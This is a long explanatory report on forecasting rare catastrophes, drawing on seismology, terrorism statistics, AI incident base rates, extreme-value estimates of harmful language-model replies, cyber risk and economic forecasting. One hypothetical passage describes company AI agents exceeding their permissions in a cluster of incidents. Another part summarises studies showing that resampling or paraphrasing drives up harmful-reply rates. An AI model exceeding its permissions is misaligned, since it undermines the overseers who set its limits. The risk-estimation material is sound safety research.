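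After the earthquake, the Italian government convened an international commission, which published its full guidance in 2011. The commission found no reliable way to predict large earthquakes. It advised governments to publish short-term probabilities regularly, in quiet times as well as during swarms, and to continuously test the models behind them against later earthquakes. It also advised them to separate scientists' estimates from decisions about what to do, and to agree in advance on the probability at which they would act. Seismologists call this practice operational earthquake forecasting.

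If it had existed in L'Aquila, residents might have heard that the risk was well above normal but still low, instead of the false statement that there was no danger. Whether that would have saved lives is uncertain, because few cities would evacuate for a chance of 2% or less.

### Testing forecasts before the earthquakes happen

A model can fit past earthquakes well because its builders adjusted it until it did. Seismologists guard against this with prospective tests, in which researchers finalize their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) traces the present system to a 2001 working group on regional models, whose members submitted competing forecasts rather than trying to agree on one. The project grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which runs such competitions around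 the world.

A typical experiment divides a region into cells and magnitudes into narrow ranges. Each team states in advance how many earthquakes it expects in each combination of cell and magnitude range over a set period. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) describes an experiment that CSEP launched in Italy in August 2009, four months after the L'Aquila earthquake, with eighteen forecasts covering five and ten years. CSEP also keeps the original forecasts so that any scientist can score them again with better methods, according to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024).

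CSEP uses separate tests for the number, locations and magnitudes of earthquakes, and another for the overall likelihood of what happened. If a model forecasts 10 independent earthquakes and 20 occur, it fails the number test, because the chance of 20 or more would be about 0.3%. Real earthquakes cluster, which makes high counts more likely than that. Newer tests allow for clustering by simulating the next day 10,000 times with each model and checking whether the real day falls within the simulated range.

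Stockman and colleagues applied this daily procedure to past Californian earthquakes. In the dataset covering the whole state, ETAS passed the number test on 95.8% of days, close to the 95% expected from a correct model. Two neural networks passed on 86–87% of days. Most days are quiet, so a high pass rate is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts the dangerous ones. All three models did poorly on the busiest days, and after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake of 2010 they all underestimated the aftershocks at first.

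Tests on withheld past data are quicker than prospective tests, which have to wait for new earthquakes, but researchers may already know what happened in the test period. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) recommends using past data to prepare for prospective tests or to supplement them. A ten-year prospective test in a region that averages one magnitude 7 earthquake per century will probably include none, so even good results will mostly concern smaller earthquakes.

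### What machine learning has added

Machine learning has helped seismologists more with detecting earthquakes than with forecasting them. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) describes earthquake catalogues that deep learning has expanded up to tenfold. In forecasting, a neural network with 13,000 adjustable parameters attracted wide attention when *Nature* published its maps of likely aftershock locations. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo then matched its accuracy with a two-parameter model, as Zhang and colleagues recount.

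Weak comparisons have made many such models look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 141 papers that used AI to forecast earthquakes and found that only about two-thirds compared their model with any baseline. Most of the baselines were other machine-learning models or a simple constant rate. Stockman and colleagues criticize a widely used Japanese test set for leaving out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, although that period included the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan. Some of the test periods also came just before training periods, so a model could learn from aftershocks of the earthquakes it was supposed to forecast.

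Stockman and colleagues compared five neural models with ETAS on Californian data, and none beat it overall. They came closest in quiet periods and did worst during large sequences. None of the neural models used the magnitudes of earlier earthquakes, while ETAS has a built-in rule that large earthquakes trigger more aftershocks.

Xiong and colleagues had more success by giving a neural network the output of ETAS as one of its inputs. On the Italian earthquakes of 2016–2017, their hybrid model was better than ETAS or a purely neural model at forecasting the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, provided it also received data on smaller ones. It did not consistently forecast magnitudes better than the Gutenberg-Richter law. Better catalogues and more flexible models can improve estimates of when activity will rise, but so far they have been of little help in forecasting how large the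 next earthquake will be.

### What AI security can borrow

Security agencies could publish long-run hazard estimates in the form seismologists use. They might state how many AI-assisted intrusions above a given cost they expect over ten years, and the chance of at least one very large one. The estimates would be rough but open to correction, and officials could use them to decide how much protection to buy before a crisis.

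Short-term probability gains may be even more useful, because some attacks make others more likely. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through a Windows flaw using an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and NotPetya used the same tool six weeks later. An agency could have published a higher probability of another attack for the weeks between. Researchers have already applied models in the ETAS family to aircraft hijackings, insurgent attacks in Iraq, and terrorism in Southeast Asia and Colombia (White, 2013). AI security would need a version in which an event can also lower the rate of later ones, since an attack may prompt thousands of companies to fix the flaw it exploited.

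AI laboratories could also make the mistake made at L'Aquila. Suppose a company's agents exceed their permissions in a cluster of minor incidents, and its safeguards stop every one. If the incidents share a cause that could also produce a serious one, the cluster is evidence that the risk has risen, even if it remains low. The company may still be tempted to tell regulators that the safeguards work and there is no danger. Publishing a probability would let it report both that the risk has risen and that it remains low.

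Under CSEP's rules, laboratories would deposit their forecasts with an independent outside body, which would score them and keep them for later re-analysis. The scoring methods can be copied from weather forecasters. A forecasting model that had performed well only on past AI incidents would then be tested on new ones.

The size law is much harder to apply to AI security, which has no equivalent of magnitude. It isn't obvious whether a theft of ten million medical records is larger or smaller than a day's shutdown of one hospital. The records of AI incidents are also short and uneven. By contrast, the statewide Californian dataset used by Stockman and colleagues contains about 100,000 earthquakes in its training and test periods, all measured on a common scale. Seismologists also estimate the magnitude below which their instruments start to miss earthquakes.

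The forces behind earthquakes are also unusually steady. The Pacific plate moves past North America by about five centimetres a year, and it will keep doing so next decade regardless of any published forecast. Attackers, unlike faults, choose targets and gain new abilities, so a long-run rate for AI security events may be out of date before there are enough events to estimate it. Even with steady forces at Parkfield, forecasters were badly wrong about the timing.

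### Power laws for terrorist attacks

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) is the closest test of the size law on human violence. It asks how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were, given the sizes of other terrorist attacks. Clauset and Woodard used data on 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed 9/11, which they counted as the 2,749 deaths in New York, and fitted several curves to the larger of the remaining attacks. One was a power law, the kind of relationship that Gutenberg and Richter's formula implies for earthquake energy.

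Under the power law, an attack that killed at least ten people had a probability of about (x/10)^−1.4 of killing x or more. For the 2,749 deaths on 9/11, this gives 0.00038. The data contained 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the expected number at least as large as 9/11 was 994 × 0.00038 = 0.38. The chance of at least one was 1 − exp(−0.38), or about 32%.

To allow for uncertainty in the exponent, Clauset and Woodard repeated the estimate on thousands of random resamples of the data and got a 30% chance of at least one attack the size of 9/11 in those 40 years. When they also let the ten-death threshold vary, the estimate rose to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Two other curves that fitted the data about equally well gave 19% and 11%. They concluded that the chance had been between 11% and 35%, and that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. Data from before 1999 gave similar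 results, which is some evidence that their fit did not depend on hindsight.

Their forecast for 2012–2021 depended heavily on the number of deadly attacks. The chance of another attack as large as 9/11 was 4–12% with 400 attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. No single attack in that decade killed as many people, but one outcome can hardly test a range this wide. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) also explains that when event sizes follow a power law, averages can drift for long periods and look like a trend, even if the underlying process has not changed.

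The journal published six comments beside the article, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter (2013) made the most damaging objection. They fitted a more flexible curve to the same data and raised the death threshold. Their estimate of the chance of an attack as large as 9/11 was 9% with a threshold of ten deaths, 1% with 50, and almost zero with 100. They compared the problem to estimating extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where data on ordinary thunderstorms are of little use for predicting the tropical storms that bring the worst floods. If attacks on the scale of 9/11 have different causes from attacks that kill a dozen people, then counting the smaller attacks is the wrong way to estimate the probability of the larger ones.

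Mohler (2013) found a similar weakness in the bombing data, where the power law fitted the 40 or 50 deadliest attacks poorly. Fitting a separate curve to the largest bombings lowered the estimated chance of one as deadly as 9/11 from 37% to about 4%. The published intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

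Other critics questioned the assumption that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Gill (2013) noted that home-grown terrorism had declined sharply in Western Europe while attacks linked to Chechnya had become frequent in the east, and that the databases mostly omit attacks that governments thwarted. White illustrated the danger with assassinations of American presidents. There had been none before 1865, so a forecaster in 1864 who relied on past frequency would have expected none over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. Schoenberg (2013) added that people can react to forecasts of human violence and so make them come true or fail.

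In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that flexible curves can overfit when a high threshold leaves only a few dozen attacks. Reich and Porter had only 33 attacks that killed more than 100 people. Clauset and Woodard also argued that the power law deserved some priority because it was the only candidate curve with a published mechanism that could explain the sizes of attacks. They admitted that statistics offers no clear way to choose between models fitted above different thresholds.

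The reply shows that the near-zero estimate is fragile, but it does not show that small attacks are a good guide to very large ones. Using forty years of data on more than 13,000 deadly attacks, specialists estimated the probability of the same event at anywhere from almost zero to about a third. An analyst who applies the method to AI-assisted attacks would have far fewer cases, and should publish results for several thresholds and curves because the choice of threshold and curve can affect the estimate more than the data do.

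## Base rates and extreme-value statistics for AI incidents

Clauset and Woodard could start from a list of more than 13,000 attacks. Lists of AI incidents are shorter, and an analyst who wants a frequency from them has to make choices that affect the answer. Estimating a base rate takes three steps. The analyst chooses a reference class (the set of past cases to learn from), counts the events in it, and divides by the exposure, which is how much opportunity such events had to occur:

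base rate = number of events / exposure

Suppose a health ministry wants to estimate the chance that attackers using AI will shut down a given hospital next year. It finds 12 such shutdowns among 2,000 hospitals over three years. That is a base rate of 12 per 6,000 hospital-years, or 0.2% per hospital per year. If 300 of the hospitals are large and suffered six of the shutdowns, the rate for large hospitals is 6/900, or about 0.7%. The narrower class fits a large hospital better, but it includes only six events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25% to 1.5%.

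### Counting incidents and measuring use

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on news reports and volunteers, groups reports of the same event into one incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) treats the database's count as a minimum because an incident is included only if journalists cover it or somebody submits it. When AI attracts more attention, journalists report failures they would once have ignored, and the count rises even if harm does not. As failures become routine, journalists may stop reporting them. Trout and colleagues suspect that this growing underreporting has a much larger effect on the count than the increased attention.

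Company reports and lawsuits have different faults. A company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it, and its count of banned accounts includes people it stopped before they did any harm. Lawsuits contain allegations, and the available list of them is mostly American. A single administrative decision can also distort the counts. In 2024 OpenAI removed shared conversation links in bulk because it was dropping a feature. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals because they would have made up over 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year. A model fitted to such counts forecasts how many incidents people will record, which may differ a good deal from how many will happen.

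AI use has also grown, so a rising incident count does not necessarily mean that each use has become more dangerous. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, looked for an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Its analysis, which Trout and colleagues present, averages four incident series (the database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits) into an index. It compares this with a usage index that combines numbers of users, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold (about 100% a year) and the usage index grew 19-fold (about 350% a year), so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

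The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When the analysts left out one series at a time, the fall ranged from 69% to 89%. OpenAI's own moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%, although better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. The analysis has three annual data points, mostly concerns consumer chatbots, and comes from a company with a stake in whether AI looks insurable. Even if the 80% fall per use is accurate, the number of incidents nearly quadrupled, and responders have to handle the total.

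The largest losses also seem to be rising. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline a few hundred dollars. By 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results that it said had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the wrongful-death suits against AI companies could settle for similar amounts. They attribute the trend to people giving AI more consequential work.

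These cases are hand-picked, and some growth in the largest loss would be expected even if individual incidents were no more dangerous than before, because a larger sample tends to have a larger maximum. If losses followed the power law with exponent 1.4 that Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorist attacks, 3.8 times as many incidents would typically make the year's largest loss about 3.8^(1/1.4) = 2.6 times as large. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is far greater, so the explanation by Trout and colleagues is plausible, but a handful of lawsuits is too little evidence to establish it.

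### Events that have never happened

If an event has never occurred, its count is zero, and dividing by any exposure gives a base rate of zero. Nobody should use that as a forecast. A more careful analyst asks how high the true rate could be without making the quiet record surprising. If the annual probability is r, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

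r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. To reject an annual risk of 0.3% with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 1,000 years without the event. The approximation is poor when there are only a few years of data. Under the exact formula, if the event has not occurred in the four years or so since ChatGPT's release, an analyst can rule out only annual risks above about 53%.

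The bound is the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, and it is a poor guide to the best single estimate. Laplace's rule of succession provides such an estimate. After n years without a catastrophe, it puts the probability of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2). Counting from ChatGPT's release gives 1/6, or 17%. Counting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name, gives 1/72, or 1.4%. Neither period contains a catastrophe, so the estimates differ only because of which years the analyst considers comparable with the next one.

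Analysts can get a tighter bound by counting smaller units. If an AI agent has completed 10 million tasks without a serious breach, the bound is 3 in 10 million per task. But if customers give it a billion tasks a year, the same bound allows 300 breaches. The units also have to be independent. A thousand companies that each run AI agents for a year without a disaster provide less than a thousand years of independent evidence, because over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues. One defect could affect hundreds of those companies on the same day.

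### The dispute over reference classes

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no suitable reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. They place forecasts on a spectrum according to how well past cases match the event being forecast. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which the insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to match with precedents, and AI extinction is harder still. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these helps to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

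They contrast this with asteroids. No one has recorded an impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to larger ones from the relationship between energy and frequency, much as seismologists do with earthquakes. The extrapolation is credible because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technical progress and government responses, and there is no comparable theory of either.

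The usual reply is that forecasters can combine several imperfect reference classes instead of finding one perfect one. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, made this case in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote. A Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements, or forced currency conversions. The forecaster takes a rate from each class and gives more weight to the closer matches.

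Averaging estimates from several reference classes works well when the classes roughly agree. If three classes give 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their ordinary average is 3.7% and their geometric average is 1%, and the forecaster has no data to show which average is better. AI-assisted intrusions have useful reference classes, such as past worms and past thefts of attack tools, which share part of the mechanism. For extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that the proposed classes omit the mechanism people worry about. Their argument applies equally to a confident estimate of one in a million, because no reference class supports that figure either.

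Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster tends to overestimate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Showing that the first forecaster is better would take on the order of a trillion questions under the Brier score and a hundred million under the logarithmic score.

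Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A tournament devoted to rare events could therefore detect the habit, though a good record on rare political events might still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

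### Compound Poisson losses

A base rate covers how often events happen, while insurers also need to know how much they cost. The standard model of total losses is the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Events arrive independently at a constant average rate. N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the cost of one event. If the costs are independent of the number of events, the expected annual loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by their average cost.

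Suppose an insurer covers an average of two events a year, of which 99% cost $1 million and 1% cost $400 million. The average cost is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 400 = $4.99 million, so the expected annual loss is about $10 million. But the chance of a $400 million event in any one year is only 1 − exp(−0.02), or about 2%. In the other 98% of years, the insurer's losses average about $2 million, and it may believe it is charging more than enough. The model also fails if one faulty update hits thousands of customers at once, because their losses are then no longer separate events.

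For the worst AI events, analysts have data on neither N nor Z. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a more basic difficulty, because nobody can list the events that should be in the model. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like and only has to estimate its frequency, but an analyst of advanced AI may be missing a whole kind of disaster. The paper divides possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already happened. An estimate based only on history in effect gives the first two groups a probability of zero.

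Carpenter and colleagues propose moving events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams repeat the exercise. Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to stay independent, and they want scenarios with enough causal detail for an underwriter to see what would have to go wrong and what might prevent it. They expect this to restrain excessive fear as well as complacency, because it limits the probability that underwriters can assign to an implausible disaster once someone has described it in detail.

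The US government already asks insurers for something similar. For its terrorism insurance programme in 2024, it described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specified the wind speed and direction, and asked each insurer to estimate its losses. Insurers can estimate Z in this exercise because they know which buildings and workers they cover. Carpenter and colleagues also want underwriters to estimate how often such a bomb will go off, which the exercise does not cover.

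In their mathematical model, the process improves on a purely historical estimate under certain assumptions. In practice, the improvement depends on whether underwriters can judge the frequency of events they have never seen. Nuclear power is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers priced its risks with remarkable accuracy from very little data. But nuclear engineers could work out how a reactor's pumps and valves might fail, whereas underwriters of AI risk have no equally detailed account of how an AI model might fail.

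### Extreme values in model behaviour

Catastrophes may be rare, but a single AI model's behaviour is easy to sample. A laboratory can test a model on thousands of queries before release and use extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate how it will behave over many more. Hydrologists use the same methods to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

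Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's replies vary at random. Each query has some probability p of producing an unwanted reply, even if the first reply looks harmless. Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they forecast how the highest p rises with the number of queries, n. Their formula amounts to

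−ln(highest p among n queries) = C × n^(−k)

The method estimates C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test set. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred typically has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase does the same, which gives 10^(−2.67) for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60, for 100,000. A laboratory that saw no bad replies in its thousand tests could still expect some after release.

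Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. When the extreme-value method used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, it came within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

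Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because sampling enough replies to find every kind of harmful answer would have cost too much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced that cost with importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

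estimated p = (1/k) Σ h(x) × (probability of x under the original model / probability of x under the altered one)

Here k is the number of replies, x is a reply, and h(x) is 1 if an automated judge classes x as harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of those replies. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimated rate of harmful replies for the original is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies directly from the original model would produce no harmful reply 95% of the time.

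In tests on five small open models, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Testing only one reply per query can be misleading. When the team took only the most likely answer from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. When they used ordinary sampling to draw 10,000 replies to each query, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

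Angell and colleagues also had another model paraphrase the queries, without trying to make them more effective, and the estimated risks often changed by several powers of ten. For one query to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A sample of 10,000 ordinary replies is too small to check the lower figure, but the size of these changes is a reason not to judge a model by one version of a question.

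They then used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries. If a share F of queries has a p below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.9% and 1,000 queries, that is 63%. The forecasts matched the outcomes well, but the test was fairly easy. The team randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to estimation and 70% to testing, so versions of the same question could appear in both sets. The test set was also little more than twice the size of the estimation set, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for sets 10 to 900 times as large as the ones they had tested.

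Both methods assume that the queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in testing. Jones and colleagues say that data from a trial release can help meet this condition but cannot account for later changes in what users ask. Their tests involved attackers who do not adapt. A real attacker who finds a new approach adds a kind of query that was missing from the test set, and the ten riskiest test queries may then be a poor guide to the worst one in deployment. FourCastNet had the same problem with the missing hurricanes. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, while an AI agent may take hundreds of steps, each changing the situation it faces next.

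### Ordinary cyber incidents

Forecasters of ordinary cyberattacks have data on many outcomes. Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each published software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the international association of incident-response teams that runs EPSS, reported that in October 2023 attackers exploited about 3,900 of some 139,000 published flaws.

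| What a defender fixes | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| Every flaw with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

With EPSS, defenders do much less work but miss more of the exploited flaws. Its developers can check this trade-off every month against thousands of new cases.

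Forecasting which organizations attackers will hit is harder. In *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026) used a database of more than 15,700 incidents since 2014. They retrieved recent news articles and podcast transcripts about each organization and its country, and had a language model turn them into numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers to estimate an organization's risk of an incident within 30 days. The test cases were from 2024 and 2025, later than the training data.

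Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen victim gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-victim. Guessing scores 50%. News and podcasts alone scored 71.4%, technical signs of poor network security scored 77.5%, and combining both with statistics on world events scored 81.3%. For incidents up to a year ahead, the combination scored 78.6%. Forecasts from news were better for attacks by states and political activists than for those by criminals, whose attacks depend less on political events.

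These figures measure how well the model separates victims from other organizations, and a model can score well on them without producing usable probabilities. About 42% of the test cases were victims, far more than in any real month. If a warning caught 70% of victims and wrongly flagged 25% of other organizations, about two-thirds of the flagged organizations in the test set would be victims. In a month when only one organization in a thousand suffers an incident, fewer than 0.3% of the flagged organizations would be victims. An insurer would have to adjust the scores to the real base rate, which is uncertain because many victims never report attacks.

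Even in this relatively good data, Fesenko and colleagues had to correct the dates of about 30% of the incidents, typically by 25 days, which matters a lot for a 30-day forecast. With thousands of cases, they could find such errors and still have enough data to compare methods.

Plentiful data on known attacks may not help AI forecasters predict the capability shifts that most concern them. EPSS scores only published flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, unveiled in April 2026, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Trout and colleagues. An attacker with a similar system could exploit a flaw before EPSS had scored it.

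## Why economic forecasts fail at turning points

Forecasters who base estimates on incident counts assume that next year will work much like the years they counted. Economists have often seen this assumption fail. When governments change taxes and trade rules, companies and households respond, and a relationship that held for twenty years may stop holding.

Economic forecasters have four main tools. A structural model describes how parts of the economy affect each other, such as how interest rates affect house-building, and solves the equations together. A time-series model extends the pattern in past data without explaining it. One simple version is

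next year's growth = μ + φ × (this year's growth − μ)

Here μ is the long-run average growth rate, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of this year's deviation from μ that carries over into next year. If μ is 3%, φ is 0.5 and growth this year is 1%, the forecast for next year is 2%. Surveys collect forecasts from banks and research institutes. Forecast combination averages the results of several models or forecasters.

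### The record on recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as any year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or 12%. They considered a recession foreseen if the average growth forecast in a monthly survey by the company Consensus Economics was below zero.

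| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly, foreseeing six of the 153 by the first April. Its record looks worse in a count that also covered very small economies. In that count, the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019).

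The figure of five in 153 is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the survey collected growth forecasts, not probabilities of recession. If a forecaster sees a 30% chance that output will shrink by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%, the average is growth of 1.5%. If a recession followed, it would count as missed, even though the forecaster's 30% was well above the base rate of 12%. But averaging cannot explain why forecasters still overestimated growth by two points in April of the recession year.

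Economic forecasts fail at turning points partly because forecasters revise them too slowly. If a forecaster takes full account of each piece of news, the next revision should be as likely to go up as down. An and colleagues found that one cut to a forecast tended to follow another, so the earlier cuts had been too small. Forecasters were also slow to recognize booms, and in December of a boom year their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Their slowness in booms counts against the idea that they saw recessions coming but were afraid to say so. AI security forecasters could check their own revisions for the same pattern without waiting for the events to happen.

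### Forecasts from 2020 to 2026

In January 2020 the forecasting company Oxford Economics (2021) expected the world economy to grow by 2.6% that year. By April it expected a fall of 3.5%, the largest three-month revision in its 40-year history. The IMF's June 2020 forecasts then proved much too pessimistic, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF's Forecasting and Policy Advice Formulation Processes*. Page (2024) found that, once the pandemic was under way, growth forecasts by the European Central Bank and its national partners were remarkably accurate when looking a few months ahead.

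The next large forecasting error was on inflation. *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge* (Koch and Noureldin, 2023) examined IMF forecasts from early 2021 to mid-2022 and found that they repeatedly underestimated how fast prices would rise and for how long. Their later paper, *How we missed the inflation surge* (2024), found that forecasters revised their inflation forecasts slowly, as they had their recession forecasts.

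Forecasters made the opposite mistake in 2023, when most big banks expected a recession that never came, according to Mouynes's *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (2026). US growth sped up instead, The Jakarta Post reported in *Why economists get their forecasts wrong* (2024). After the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, the IMF cut its forecast of US growth that year to 1.8%, then raised it to 2.0% in October, according to Ram Mohan's *2025 was a reckoning for 'experts' who claim to forecast the future* (2026). *World economy near its breaking point, IMF cautions* (Gulf News, 2026) reports a later IMF figure of 2.3% for 2025.

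The IMF's forecast of world growth for 2026 was accurate despite very large errors in its forecasts for individual countries. *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) forecast world growth of 3.1%, and a year later the IMF still expected 3.1%, although the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in between. The 2025 report also forecast growth of 4.0% for Saudi Arabia, 6.1% for Qatar and 3.9% for Kuwait. By October 2026 the IMF expected their economies to shrink by 3.3%, 15.6% and 16.7%, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). It also expected deep recessions in Iran, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates, where it had forecast growth a year before. The world figure stayed the same because heavy investment in AI offset the damage from the war. Similarly, a forecast of the total number of AI incidents could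 be accurate even if the number of attacks on hospitals had been badly underestimated.

The IMF did try to allow for the war in the April edition of its *World Economic Outlook* (2026). It replaced the usual central forecast with a "reference forecast", which assumed that disruption would fade by the middle of the year, and added scenarios for a longer war. Brooks (2026), in *No Need for FOMO about this WEO*, advised readers to ignore the exercise, partly because he expected the war to end within weeks. The war was still going on in October, and oil cost more than $100 a barrel.

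Many commercial forecasts are too vague to score. Mouynes graded 135 year-ahead outlooks that fifteen institutions published over a decade, and only 16% named the event that later moved markets. She runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so she may have an interest in making rival outlooks look bad. Deciding which event moved a market also takes some judgement. Her complaint that the outlooks give no odds or deadlines is easier to verify, and it applies equally to annual lists of "top AI risks".

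### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason why economic relationships break down. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may change when the policy does. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In a simplified form, with everything in per cent, it might be

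unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When prices rise faster than expected, the wages workers have already agreed to cost employers less relative to those prices, so employers hire more people. Suppose the central bank normally keeps inflation at 2%, and everyone expects 2%. In the occasional year when inflation reaches 4%, unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. An economist who studies these years may conclude that two extra points of inflation will always lower unemployment by one point. But if the government then aims for 4% inflation every year, workers come to expect it and demand bigger pay rises. Unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation stays at 4%.

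In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith found evidence of two such shifts in annual data for the United Kingdom from 1857 to 1987 and for the United States from 1892. Both were major changes in how wages responded. The first coincided with the end of the gold standard in 1914, and the second with the break-up of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s.

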